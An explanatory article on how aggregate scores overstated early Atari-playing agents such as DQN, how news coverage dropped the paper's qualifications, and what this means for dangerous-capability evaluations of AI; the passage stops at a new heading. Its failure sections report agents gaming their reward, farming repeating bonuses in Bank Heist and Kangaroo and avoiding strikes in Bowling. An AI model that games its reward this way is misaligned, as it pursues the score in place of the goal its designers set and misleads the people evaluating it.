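# How aggregate scores overstated early Atari-playing agents, and what this teaches about evaluating dangerous AI capabilities

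## The Atari benchmark and how its scores are combined

An aggregate score is one number that summarises results on many tasks, such as a mean or a median. From 2015 on, researchers called a series of AI agents human-level or superhuman at Atari video games based on their aggregate scores over about fifty games. Later work found that much of that impression came from the choice of average, the human chosen for comparison and the rules of the test. Developers and governments now test far more capable systems for dangerous skills, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and they too often report a headline figure in place of many separate results. The Atari results are useful for studying what such a figure leaves out, because researchers have published scores for each game and anyone can recalculate the aggregates.

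### The Arcade Learning Environment

The Atari 2600 is a home games console from 1977 with more than 500 games. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) presented software that connects a computer program to an emulated copy of the console. The program receives the screen, a grid of 160 by 210 pixels in up to 128 colours, and sends back one of 18 actions (nine joystick positions, each with or without the button pressed). It also receives the change in the game's score as its reward.

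Most programs that play these games learn by reinforcement learning. The agent, the program that chooses the actions, starts out acting more or less at random. When points follow an action, the learning algorithm adjusts the agent to choose such actions more often in similar situations. After millions of screens, the agent has a policy, a rule for choosing an action based on what is on the screen. Nobody explains the game to the agent, so it learns from the score, which researchers also use to evaluate it. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) point out a drawback of this in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*. In some games, an agent can accumulate points by repeating a loop of small rewards, without ever attempting what a human player would consider the aim.

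Bellemare and colleagues wanted to test general competence, the ability to do well at many different tasks without tailoring to any one of them. They chose Atari games because the games are varied, pose the kinds of problems that might come up in practice, and were written by outsiders, so the researchers' own preferences had not shaped the tasks. They also proposed tuning and testing on separate games. They tuned their own methods on only five games, then ran the finished methods on fifty others drawn at random from 123 suitable titles. One method, which tried to pick out objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the five tuning games but much worse on the rest. Later researchers kept to this split only sometimes. Machado and colleagues found that some had tuned on the whole suite and some had tuned separately for each game.

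### Putting the games on one scale

Raw scores from different games do not average sensibly. A perfect game of Pong earns 21 points, while a strong agent's score at Crazy Climber runs past 100,000. Researchers therefore convert each result into a human-normalised score, on which random play counts as 0% and a chosen human's play as 100%:

human-normalised score = 100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

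The standard human scores in this formula come from *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, the 2015 paper by Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues behind the claim that an agent called the deep Q-network, or DQN, played at human level. The scores were set by a professional games tester, and most later work has kept them as the 100% mark (the tester baseline).

In Breakout, for example, the player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall. *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* (2021) reproduces a table of 2015 scores in which random play averaged 1.7 points, the tester 31.8 and DQN 401.2. The tester beat random play by 30.1 points and DQN beat it by 399.5, so DQN's human-normalised score is 100 × 399.5 / 30.1, or about 1,327%.

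A figure of that size depends on the tester as well as the agent. At Video Pinball, the tester beat the random score of 16,257 by only 1,041 points, so DQN's 42,684 points come to 2,539%. The Boxing percentage is even more sensitive to the human score. In the 2015 table the tester scored 4.3 points, so DQN's 71.8 points come to 1,707%. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) uses a reference table, also credited to Mnih and colleagues, with a human Boxing score of 12.1, which makes the same 71.8 points about 598%. Human scores also vary widely with the player. The beginner who played Seaquest, a submarine game, for Bellemare and colleagues averaged 156 points, while the tester averaged 20,182.

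### Combining the scores

Bellemare and colleagues ran into trouble with averages in their first results. One of their five learning methods scored 3,365 points at the game Zaxxon, while the best of the simple, non-learning players they used for comparison scored 2. When they normalised scores against those simple players, the method looked far better on average than its four rivals, entirely because of Zaxxon.

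Two invented agents playing eight games illustrate the effect. The figures are human-normalised scores in per cent, sorted from each agent's worst game to its best.

| | Worst | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0 | 0 | 40 | 70 | 90 | 400 | 1,200 | 3,000 |
| Agent B | 80 | 90 | 105 | 110 | 120 | 135 | 150 | 190 |

Agent A is brilliant at three games and useless at two. Agent B is never far from the tester. Six statistics are in common use for comparing such agents:

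| Statistic | How to compute it | Agent A | Agent B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Add the scores and divide by the number of games | 600% | 122.5% | A |
| Median | Take the middle score, or the midpoint of the middle two | 80% | 115% | B |
| Capped mean | Cut every score off at 100%, count negative scores as 0%, then take the mean | 62.5% | 96.3% | B |
| 5th percentile | Find the score that one game in twenty falls below; with eight games it lies about a third of the way from the worst score to the second worst | 0% | 83.5% | B |
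| Games above human level | Count the scores over 100% | 3 | 6 | B |
| Interquartile mean | Leave out the top and bottom quarters, then take the mean of the rest | 150% | 117.5% | A |

Agent A's mean would rise by 375 points if it doubled its best score, from 3,000% to 6,000%, but by only 25 points if it learned to play its two hopeless games as well as the tester. A team that wanted a higher mean would therefore do best to work on the game its agent already played best. Runs with extremely high scores are common in Atari results, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) gives this as a reason why the mean overstates an agent's typical performance.

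The median avoids that problem but can hide failures on many games. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) observe in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that an agent can score zero on nearly half the tasks without any change in its median. Agent A's score in a third game could drop from 40% to 0%, and its median would still be 80%.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, partly because it is steadier than the median when researchers can afford only a few training runs. It falls sharply if an agent fails at nearly half the games. It is no guard against failure in a few, however. With eight games, the bottom quarter is exactly the two games at which Agent A scores nothing, and the interquartile mean would be the same if A had scored 39% in both. Meanwhile A's 400% survives the trimming and lifts it above Agent B. (In practice the trimming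 applies to all runs of all games pooled together; with one run per game the result is the same.)

The capped mean rewards fixing failures instead of raising scores that are already high. Doubling Agent A's best score adds nothing to it, while fixing the agent's failures in two games adds 25 points. Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, prefer it as a description of general performance because an agent can raise it only by improving on games where it scores below the human level. However, it does not distinguish a score of 100% from one of 3,000%. Agarwal and colleagues propose a related measure, the optimality gap, which is the average shortfall from a target score. With a target of 100% and no score below zero, the gap equals 100 minus the capped mean, which is 37.5 points for Agent A and 3.75 for Agent B.

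The number of games in which an agent is above human level is easy to understand, but it depends on where human level is set. Mnih and colleagues set it at 75% of the tester's score, and Badia and colleagues set it at 100%. Agent B reaches human level in all eight games with the 75% threshold, but in six with the 100% threshold.

One remedy is to replace the single number with a performance profile, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as a curve giving the share of results at or above each possible score. Agent B scores at least 50% on all eight games, while Agent A does so on only five. But Agent A scores at least 200% on three games, and Agent B never does. Their curves therefore cross, which means that different statistics can rank the agents differently. Agarwal and colleagues found that, on benchmarks with many tasks, one real agent's curve seldom lies wholly above another's,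 and that the order of well-known Atari agents changed with the statistic. Some later papers report several statistics. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), for example, gives the mean, median, capped mean and 5th percentile.

### Three meanings of "human-level at Atari"

The choice of statistic matters more because "human-level at Atari" can mean at least three different things.

It can mean that the agent's scores match or exceed the tester's on average. Agent A meets this standard easily if the average is the mean, which is six times the human level, but not if it is the median.

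It can mean that an agent is adequate in every game. Neither invented agent qualifies. Agent B, for example, falls short of the tester in two games. An average can't show whether an agent meets this standard. That takes the agent's worst score, or a count of the games in which it is adequate, which must equal the total number of games. On the usual suite of 57 games, Badia and colleagues reported the first agent to meet the standard in 2020, five years after the DQN paper.

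It can also mean skill that carries over, so that an agent that has learned some games can play a new one, or a changed version of an old one, without starting again. No statistic in the table measures this kind of skill, because every score comes from a game the agent had trained on. Testing for it requires games that are new to the agent.

For their 2015 result, Mnih and colleagues trained a separate network for each of their 49 games, with the same network design, learning procedure and settings throughout. Because they stressed that they had used one algorithm for every game, readers could easily take the result for a claim about skill that carries over between games. But the network that excelled at Breakout had never seen Pong and could not have used anything learned there. Only the method for training the networks was general. That was a real advance, since earlier methods had relied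 on features designed by hand, but it differs from the generality of the human tester, who played every game. Two years later, Machado and colleagues wrote that most work on the benchmark still trained agents separately for each game. They listed transfer between games as an open problem, on which the few attempts had covered about a dozen rather similar games.

### Dangerous-capability evaluations

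A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system could seriously help someone cause great harm, for example through a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Evaluators give the system proxy tasks and judge from the results whether it is near a capability threshold, a level of ability that unlocks severe harm (*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, 2025). Developers set these thresholds in advance and tie safeguards to them. One of Anthropic's thresholds, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), is the ability to give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, and a model that reaches it requires stronger protection. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), such thresholds are the most common way of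 deciding which risks from the most advanced systems are acceptable. Companies and governments partly rely on these evaluations when they decide whether to release a model (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons.

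For these decisions, the scores that matter may be the highest or the lowest in the table. If the eight games were eight separate ways of causing harm, Agent A's 3,000% would be the alarming result, and both the median and the capped mean would hide it. If they were eight steps that an attacker had to complete in order, with no human to do the steps the agent couldn't, the attack would fail because of Agent A's two zeros, and the mean of 600% would greatly overstate the danger.

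## The 2015 DQN paper and its claim of human-level play

DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought in 2014, published the DQN paper in *Nature* on 26 February 2015. In the abstract, Mnih and colleagues described the agent's level across 49 games as "comparable to that of a professional human games tester". Members of the same team had claimed much less for an earlier agent in 2013. They reported results on seven games and said it played better than an expert human on three of them (Breakout, Enduro and Pong), in a passage reproduced in Mind Hacks' *pwned by a self learning ai* (2015).

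### How DQN learns

DQN's network takes in the last four screens, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels and stripped of colour, and puts out one number for each available action. This number, written Q, estimates the total reward the agent will collect if it takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards counting slightly less than immediate ones. To play, the agent takes the action with the highest Q. To learn, it compares its estimate with a target based on what happened next:

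target = reward just received + 0.99 × (highest Q on the next screen)

The learning algorithm then adjusts the network to bring Q closer to the target. Earlier attempts to do this with large neural networks tended to be unstable, so Mnih and colleagues added two techniques to stabilize training. First, the agent stores its million most recent experiences and learns from random samples of them rather than from a long run of nearly identical screens. Second, an older copy of the network, updated at intervals, computes the targets so that they do not shift with every adjustment. The agent acts entirely at random at first, and the share of random actions falls to one in ten over the first million frames.

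### From raw scores to "human-level"

Mnih and colleagues compared DQN with earlier learning algorithms and with the human tester. They chose the 49 games because published results were available for all the earlier algorithms. DQN beat the best earlier algorithm on 43 games, even though those algorithms used extra knowledge about Atari games. This result doesn't depend on the human scores, so the later disputes about human level don't affect it.

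To compare DQN with the tester, the researchers converted each score into a human-normalised score and sorted the games in a bar chart. A line at 75% of the tester's level separated the games at "human-level or above" from the rest. The article gives no argument for choosing 75%. DQN scored above the line on 29 games.

The claim of human-level play therefore rested on a count of games. The averages came from later work, starting with *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015). That paper introduced an improved agent, Double DQN, and listed DQN's result on every game for comparison. It gave DQN's mean and median, and the other figures below are calculated from its per-game percentages.

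| Statistic | DQN on 49 games |
|---|---|
| Mean | 241% |
| Interquartile mean | 102% |
| Median | 93.5% |
| Capped mean | 72% |
| 5th percentile | about 6% |
| Games at 75% or more | 29 |
| Games at 100% or more | 23 |

DQN's mean normalized score was well over twice the tester's, even though it lost to the tester on more games than it won. Its median and interquartile mean were both close to the tester's level, so "comparable" is a fair description of DQN's result on a typical game.

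DQN reached the 75% threshold on 29 games and matched the human tester in full on 23. The six games that make up the difference are Enduro, Fishing Derby, Up and Down, Ice Hockey, Q*bert and H.E.R.O., where DQN scored between 76% and 98%. The claim of human-level play on "more than half" of the 49 games requires at least 25, and DQN reaches 25 with any threshold up to 93.5%. The claim would fail if human level meant matching the tester in full.

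Neither count is exact. On Time Pilot, DQN averaged 5,947 points and the tester 5,925, but DQN's score had a standard deviation of 1,600 points between games, so thirty games are far too few to establish a 22-point lead. DQN's lead on Kung-Fu Master is also within the margin of error. *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* points out that each score also came from a single training run. That paper's faster version of DQN reached the 75% mark on 33 games, but some individual results changed greatly. Frostbite rose from 6% to 60%, and Star Gunner fell from 598% to 126%. Some of that will be due to the changes in the program and some to chance.

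### The spread behind the count

The percentages in the chart ranged from zero to more than 2,500%. The raw scores for eleven of the games, from tables by van Hasselt and colleagues, show what they represent.

| Game | Random | Tester | DQN | Human-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 17,298 | 42,684 | 2,539% |
| Star Gunner | 664 | 10,250 | 57,997 | 598% |
| Pong | −20.7 | 9.3 | 18.9 | 132% |
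| Time Pilot | 3,568 | 5,925 | 5,947 | 101% |
| Enduro | 0 | 310 | 302 | 97% |
| Q*bert | 164 | 13,455 | 10,596 | 78% |
| River Raid | 1,339 | 13,513 | 8,316 | 57% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 15,693 | 2,311 | 13% |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 1,788 | 2.5% |
| Gravitar | 173 | 2,672 | 307 | 5% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,367 | 0 | 0% |

DQN earned less than 75% of the human score on twenty games. It earned less than 50% on twelve of these and less than 10% on five. On Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must explore a long way before earning any points, it never scored.

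Video Pinball, Boxing and Breakout, the three highest-scoring games, account for 47% of the sum used to calculate the mean. The mean of the other 46 games is 136%. In *An overview of the evaluation procedures for the Atari 2600 domain*, the blogger yobibyte (2017) found that the same weakness affected comparisons between agents. Double DQN's mean was about 37% higher than DQN's, but only 19% higher without Video Pinball. Nearly half of the apparent progress therefore came from a game on which DQN's lead over random play was already 25 times the tester's.

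### The terms of the comparison

The tester was a professional games tester but not a noted player of these games. According to Mnih and colleagues, the tester practised each game for about two hours and then played about 20 episodes of at most five minutes each, and the average score from those episodes was set as 100%. The tester used the same emulator as the agent, with the sound off, and could not pause, save or reload.

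DQN trained on each game for 50 million decisions. Each decision held for four frames, so this came to 200 million frames, or about 38 days of continuous play at normal speed. That is some 460 times the tester's two hours of practice. The gap rules out any claim that DQN learned as fast as a person, though it doesn't invalidate a claim about how well the trained agent plays. The tester's short practice also makes the human score a modest benchmark, since people keep improving at a video game long after two hours and the world records are far higher.

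The five-minute limit also affected the human baseline. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) gives human scores for games of up to 30 minutes. The human score rises from 310 to 861 on Enduro, from 5,775 to 16,927 on Beam Rider and from 13,157 to 47,389 on Asteroids. It falls by half on Assault, so the two sets of scores differ in more than the time limit. Agents also gain from longer games, so their results relative to humans can rise or fall. Double DQN's result falls from 135% in the five-minute test to 81% in the 30-minute one on Beam Rider, but rises from 103% to 141% on Enduro. Under a short limit, a player who was about to lose can score the same as one who would have survived for another half an hour.

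Several other rules applied only to the agent.

- **Clipped rewards.** During training, every gain in points counted as +1 and every loss as −1. This let one set of settings serve games with very different scoring, but it meant that DQN could not tell a large prize from a small one. The test itself used the real scores, so this rule probably cost DQN points.
- **The life counter.** In games with several lives, the emulator told the learning program how many were left, and the program treated each lost life as the end of an episode. In the abstract, Mnih and colleagues described DQN as receiving "only the pixels and the game score". They disclosed the life count in the methods section.
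- **Speed.** DQN chose an action 15 times a second. Mnih and colleagues put the fastest rate at which a person can press the fire button at about 10 times a second, and held the random player to that rate. yobibyte asks why DQN was allowed to go faster, and notes that in Video Pinball quick pressing alone can earn a very good score.
- **Random actions.** In the test, one action in twenty was random, and each episode began with up to 30 idle moves, so that no two games were quite alike. The random actions made DQN's task harder. The idle moves made only a weak test of whether it could cope with new situations, and its median fell by about half when later researchers used longer games that began from positions a human player had reached.

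Mnih and colleagues tuned the learning algorithm's settings on Pong, Breakout, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Beam Rider, then kept them fixed for the other games. All five are included in the 49 games reported, and DQN beat the tester on four of them. Excluding them barely changes the share of games on which DQN reached the 75% mark, which falls from 59% to 57% (25 of 44), but the median score drops from 93.5% to 86%.

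The choice of which version of the agent to test probably helped DQN more. An agent's skill does not rise steadily during training. van Hasselt and colleagues trained DQN six times on each of several games and found that its scores on Asterix and Wizard of Wor collapsed partway through, as its estimates of future reward grew far too high. In their own experiments, which closely followed the 2015 set-up, they evaluated the agent after every million decisions and kept the best policy found. DeepMind researchers who built a larger version of DQN did the same, and described the practice as "following DQN" in a sentence quoted by yobibyte. The published scores therefore come from the agent near its peak. This is a reasonable way to choose the best available player, but the scores then give little idea of how well an agent would play if training stopped on a fixed date.

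### What the authors wrote

The paper's title uses the phrase "human-level control" without qualification. In the abstract, Mnih and colleagues claimed a level comparable to the tester's "across a set of 49 games", which a reader could take to mean nearly all of them. In the body, they reported that DQN scored over 75% of the human score on 29 games. They worded the claim most carefully in the bar chart's caption, where they limited it to "the majority of games" and explained that they counted 75% or above as broadly comparable.

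Mnih and colleagues also made a claim that their own chart contradicts. To show how varied DQN's successes were, they listed River Raid, Boxing and Enduro as games in which it "excels". DQN beat the tester only at Boxing. It scored 97% on Enduro and 57% on River Raid, which is well below their threshold for human-level play.

The 2015 DQN paper disclosed its agent's failures, reporting the score for every game, including the zero, and showing the failures clearly at one end of its chart. It named Montezuma's Revenge as an example of games that remained "a major challenge" for all existing agents, including DQN. Nearly every criticism in this section relies on numbers or methods that the paper reported. The overstatement is mainly in the title and abstract, which are what most people read, and which left out both the 75% definition and the twenty games on which DQN fell below it.

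### How the qualifications were lost

Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) kept the 75% figure in *From Pixels to Actions*, a post on the company's research blog, but they called the "games tester" a "professional human player", which suggests someone who plays for a living. They repeated the list of games at which DQN excelled, including River Raid, and called DQN the first demonstration of "a general purpose learning agent". They reprinted the bar chart but did not mention in the text any game that DQN failed to learn.

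Lifeboat Foundation's *DQN*, a repost apparently from DeepMind since it refers to "our algorithm", makes a stronger version of the claim. It says the agent mastered a range of games "to superhuman level" and surpassed the professional's "overall performance". The second claim holds for the mean but not the median.

In June 2016, David Silver of DeepMind wrote in a company post, also titled *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, that DQN had reached human level in "almost half" of the games. That fits the 23 games counted at the 100% threshold, not the 29 counted at 75%. The company had evidently moved to the stricter definition without mentioning that the change turned a majority into a minority. In the same post, Silver credited DeepMind with the first agents to achieve human-level performance "across many challenging domains".

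The program was at least 75% as good as a human in 29 of the 49 games, but several reporters wrote that it was better. Borenstein (2015), in *HAL wins*, a story for the Associated Press, wrote that it "did better than humans in 29 out of 49 games". Gibney (2015), in *Game-playing software holds lessons for neuroscience*, a news report for *Nature*, wrote that it could beat a professional in more than half of the games. The Christian Science Monitor's *Google's AI could probably beat you at Atari* said it played at a professional's level or better on "most of the games". BBC Newsround's story for children, *Artificial Intelligence machine plays video games like a pro*, opened by saying that a machine had taught itself to play video games "better than a human".

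Borenstein also reported that DQN did 26 times better than humans at video pinball. The figure presumably comes from DQN's human-normalised score of 2,539%, but in points DQN scored only about two and a half times as much as the tester.

News headlines left out qualifications that the articles included. Science News' *Artificial intelligence conquers Space Invaders, Pong, Q\*bert* gives the 75% criterion correctly, but its headline names Q\*bert, one of the six games on which DQN met that criterion and still scored below the tester. Jacobson (2015), *Artificial intelligence program teaches itself to play Atari games*, also gave the 75% figure, but its headline included the claim that the program could beat the reader's high score. The Guardian's *Google develops computer program capable of learning tasks independently* gave the figure too, and added that on some games the agent "fared far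 worse" than humans.

Reporters picked up the limits that DeepMind's researchers described aloud more than they did the definition in the caption. At a news conference, Demis Hassabis, the company's co-founder, said that DQN could not carry what it had learned from one situation to another, which even toddlers can do. Borenstein, Jacobson and Gibney all reported this limit, and most of the longer stories also mentioned DQN's trouble with Ms. Pac-Man. Hassabis was less helpful on training time. BBC's *Google machine learns to master video games* quotes him as saying that the system works out a new game "after a few hours of game play", but the published scores took 38 days of game play.

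City AM's *Man Vs machine* counted the bars in the paper's chart, gave the result as 26 games to the humans and 23 to the AI, and concluded that "humans still have the upper hand". Researchers later worded the claim more carefully too. In the journal version of their review of the benchmark, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2018) credited DQN with human-level control in "a large fraction of Atari 2600 games", which is true whether human level is set at 75% or 100% of the human score.

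## The games that agents failed

DQN fell below the 75% line on twenty of its 49 games, and later agents failed several of the same ones. The failures had a few recurring causes. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) sorts the games by how hard it is to explore them, that is, to discover which actions lead to points. In most games, an agent that follows its current policy and occasionally acts at random finds enough points to learn from. The paper classes 17 games as too hard for this method. Ten of these, such as Ms. Pac-Man, give points often, but in the other seven, the hard-exploration games, points are so rare that random play almost never finds any.

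Other causes of failure have little to do with exploration. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) trained stronger successors of DQN and described several of these causes in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* Badia and colleagues discussed games in which the consequences of an action arrive late.

| Cause of failure | Games |
|---|---|
| Rare reward | Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall, Private Eye, Venture, Freeway, Gravitar, Solaris |
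| Delayed consequences | Skiing, Solaris |
| Clipped rewards | Bowling |
| Loops of small rewards | Bank Heist, Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull, Tutankham |
| Missing background knowledge | River Raid |

Researchers added Pitfall, Skiing and Solaris when they moved from the 49 games used to test DQN in 2015 to a suite of 57, which made the test harder.

### Rare reward

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player guides an explorer through a pyramid of 24 rooms full of traps. The first points come from a key in the first room. To get it, the player must:

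1. climb down a ladder from the starting platform;
2. jump to a rope and get from there to a ledge;
3. climb down a second ladder to the floor;
4. walk left and jump over a skull;
5. climb a third ladder and jump to the key.

The game pays nothing until the last of these moves, and a fall or a touch of the skull costs a life.

Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, write the chance of reaching the key as the product of the chances of completing each stage. If there are five stages and random joystick movements complete each one time in ten, they complete all five in a row once in 100,000 attempts. If they complete each stage one time in twenty, they complete all five once in 3.2 million attempts. For the real game, Salimans and Chen put the rate at about one reward per half a million random steps.

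If a step is one of DQN's decisions, that comes to about nine hours of play per key. DQN acted mainly at random only during its first million frames, or 250,000 decisions. Even if all those actions had been random, it would have found half a key on average. After that, it mostly followed a policy learned from rewards that were almost all zero. If it had played at random for all 50 million decisions, it would have found the key about a hundred times, and its memory of a million experiences would have held only about two examples at any moment.

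Two experiments support the view that rare rewards were the main obstacle. *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that A3C, a 2016 DeepMind algorithm that learns from many copies of a game at once, still scored 0 after more than 200 million frames. Its actions tended to kill the explorer almost immediately. When the researchers rewarded the agent for reaching chosen spots in the first room, it learned to leave the room consistently and averaged 400 points.

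Salimans and Chen changed the agent's starting point and left the rewards alone. They recorded a human playing the game and first started the agent near the end of that recording. Each time the agent could match the human's score from its starting point, they moved that point a little earlier, until it reached the beginning. In a toy problem with a row of N two-way choices, where any mistake sends the agent back to the start, random search needs about 2ᴺ steps to find the reward. Working backwards takes a number of steps that grows with N². For 20 choices, this reduces the number of steps from about a million to a few hundred.

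DQN's score of exactly zero was also partly due to how it learned. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (Sasikumar, 2017) tested a simpler agent that explored with the same kind of random actions but passed credit for a reward back over many earlier actions. It learned to fetch the key reliably and averaged about 400 points, though it rarely got out of the first room alive. DQN's learning rule passes credit back one decision at a time, which is slow when the reward is hundreds of decisions away and the agent has few examples of reaching it.

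*Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (Hosu and Rebedea, 2016) notes that a person playing Montezuma's Revenge who finds the explorer on a ladder will try only up and down, while DQN chooses among all 18 actions. It also points out that the game doesn't penalize standing still. In Pong or Breakout, an agent that does nothing soon loses points or the game, so it learns quickly that it has to act.

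Pitfall is harder still. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) reports that the game has only 32 rewards in 255 rooms, and that many actions along the way lose the agent a few points. An agent that explores therefore loses points long before it finds any, and learns to stand still or move back and forth near the start. Toromanoff and colleagues describe the same outcome in Tennis, where agents learned not to serve.

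In Private Eye, the player drives a detective around a city, catches thieves who appear briefly at windows, and returns stolen goods to the right buildings. The largest reward is for catching the last thief, which counts only after all the stolen goods have been returned. Parts of the map look identical, so a player has to remember where the car has been. DQN could not do this because it saw only the last four screens.

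Venture is misleading in another way. Outside the rooms, the player is a tiny dot that can only run from goblins. Inside a room, the player can shoot monsters but earns nothing for it, and the first points come from picking up a treasure. Sasikumar's agent scored 0 on Venture without help exploring.

### Novelty bonuses

The usual remedy for rare reward was to pay the agent for seeing something new. Bellemare and colleagues added a bonus to the game's own reward at every step:

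bonus = 0.05 / √(N + 0.01)

Here N is the number of times the agent has seen the current screen. A new screen gives a bonus of 0.5, a screen seen once before gives about 0.05, and a screen seen 100 times gives 0.005. The bonus gives the agent something to learn from before it has scored any points. As the bonus for familiar screens shrinks, the agent moves on to others.

Exact screens seldom repeat, so a literal count would be zero nearly everywhere. Bellemare and colleagues instead used a statistical model that estimates how probable a screen is, given all the screens so far. If p is the model's estimate before it learns from the current screen and p′ the estimate afterwards, the count is:

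N = p(1 − p′) / (p′ − p)

Suppose the model has been trained on 100 screens, one of them identical to the current one. Training on the current screen raises its estimated probability from 1/100 to 2/101, and the formula gives N = 1, the correct count. The formula also works for screens that are only similar to earlier ones, because the model gives similar screens similar probabilities. A large jump in the estimate means that the screen was unfamiliar, so N is small and the bonus is large.

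After 50 million frames, an agent based on Double DQN had visited 15 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge with this bonus and two without it. With the bonus, its average score reached 3,439 after 100 million frames. Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models*, replaced the statistical model with a neural network and also made large gains on Private Eye and Venture. They found that a good part of the success on Montezuma's Revenge came from a second change, training the agent partly on the total reward that followed each action rather than only on its own estimates.

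The scores below come from tests with different rules, so small differences between them mean little.

| Agent | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|
| DQN (2015) | 0 | −286 |
| Double DQN (2015) | 0 | 0 or less |
| A3C (2016) | 0 | −9 |
| A3C with novelty bonus (2016) | 143 | −156 |
| Double DQN with novelty bonus (2016) | 3,439 | 0 or less |
| Ostrovski and colleagues' bonus agents (2017) | 3,706 | 0 or less |
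| Rainbow (2017) | 154 | 0 |
| Best novelty-bonus agents (2018) | about 11,500 | 0 or less |

Rainbow, which combines six improvements to DQN, was far better than DQN on most games, and its median score was about twice the tester's level. It still made almost no progress on these two games. *Rainbow* (2017) lists its Pitfall score as 0.0, which is what an agent gets by doing nothing. That score is 286 points higher than DQN's. The novelty bonus made A3C worse at Pitfall, presumably because it encouraged the agent to keep moving and so to keep losing points.

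The bonus agents of 2016 and 2017 came close to the tester's 4,367 points on Montezuma's Revenge. In 2018, OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction-based rewards* reported the first agent to beat average human performance on the game without demonstrations. The agent's bonus depends on how badly one network predicts the output of another, fixed network with random settings. Predictions are poor on unfamiliar screens and improve with repetition, so the bonus favors new screens without counting past visits. The agent sometimes found all 24 rooms of the first level.

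Salimans and Chen's agent scored 74,500 in the same year, in a test with very little randomness, but it relied on the human recording for most of its exploration. Their table of earlier results lists a score of 6,600 on Montezuma's Revenge for Bellemare and colleagues. That score came from one exceptional run and was nearly twice the average of 3,439, but the table lists it beside averages.

Novelty bonuses have their own weaknesses. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that an agent uses up the bonus along a path as it explores, so if it turns to another area, there may be no bonus left to draw it back to where it stopped. The random actions that agents use to explore can also knock them off a long, delicate route before they reach its end. Ecoffet and colleagues built Go-Explore to avoid both problems and reported much higher scores, but under rules that other researchers disputed.

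### Delayed consequences

In Skiing, the player races downhill between pairs of flags, with a five-second penalty for each missed gate. Badia and colleagues explain that the agent receives its reward only at the finish, based on the total time. An agent that misses an early gate gets no signal at the time, and the final time doesn't show which gate it missed.

DQN discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.99 per decision, which makes this almost impossible to learn. In a one-minute run of 900 decisions, a five-second penalty at the finish is multiplied by 0.99⁹⁰⁰, or about 0.0001, so at the start it counts for less than a thousandth of a second. With a factor of 0.9999, the highest that Badia and colleagues used, the same penalty still counts for about 4.6 seconds.

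Bellemare and colleagues classed Skiing as easy to explore. A skier moving at random reaches the finish and receives a reward, so the agent easily finds one. The difficulty is connecting that reward to the actions responsible for it. As one would expect, the novelty bonus did not help. Skiing is on their list of failures for DQN and for A3C both with and without the bonus.

In Solaris, a space game, rewards are rare and come long after the actions that lead to them. A3C scored 2,157 points without the bonus and 2,176 with it. Badia and colleagues had more success by doubling the length of play over which an agent called R2D2 traced its errors back to earlier decisions.

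### Clipped rewards, loops and missing knowledge

DQN and many of its successors trained on clipped rewards, with every gain counted as +1. In Bowling, this changes the best strategy. Toromanoff and colleagues explain that a perfect game of strikes gives a single reward of 300 points, which the agent receives as +1. If it knocks down three pins with one ball and four with the next, it receives +2 for seven points. So the agents learned to avoid strikes and spares and knock down a few pins at a time, which increased their training reward but led to poor scores.

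Rainbow also clipped rewards, and in one of the two test protocols it scored about 39 points at Bowling, fewer than DQN's 50 or so. But clipping may not fully explain the low scores, because Bellemare and colleagues' novelty bonus raised A3C's Bowling score from 33 to 69 with rewards still clipped.

In Bank Heist, the player drives through a series of towns robbing banks. Toromanoff and colleagues found that their agent had learned to exploit a bonus that reappears after a change of level, collecting it repeatedly until time ran out. They saw similar loops in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham. In Kangaroo, the agent collected easy rewards on the first level and never tried to reach the second. Clipping probably encourages these loops, because a large reward for finishing a level counts no more than a small one. A looping agent still earns points steadily, so its score isn't zero,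 and someone has to watch it play to notice the failure.

River Raid depends on knowledge that people have before they start playing. The player flies a plane up a river and refuels by flying over fuel tanks. Shooting a tank earns points at once, while refuelling earns none immediately. A person who recognises the tank understands why it might be worth keeping, but the agents shot the tanks and soon crashed. Toromanoff and colleagues doubt that better exploration alone would solve this. The game also involves a delayed consequence, since the plane runs out of fuel some time after the mistake, so the categories overlap.

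Toromanoff and colleagues offered these explanations as intuitions, based on how their trained agents behaved. They did not test the explanations by removing one cause at a time, as Salimans and Chen in effect did for Montezuma's Revenge, so their account of Bowling and River Raid is plausible but less certain.

### Fixing one game and breaking another

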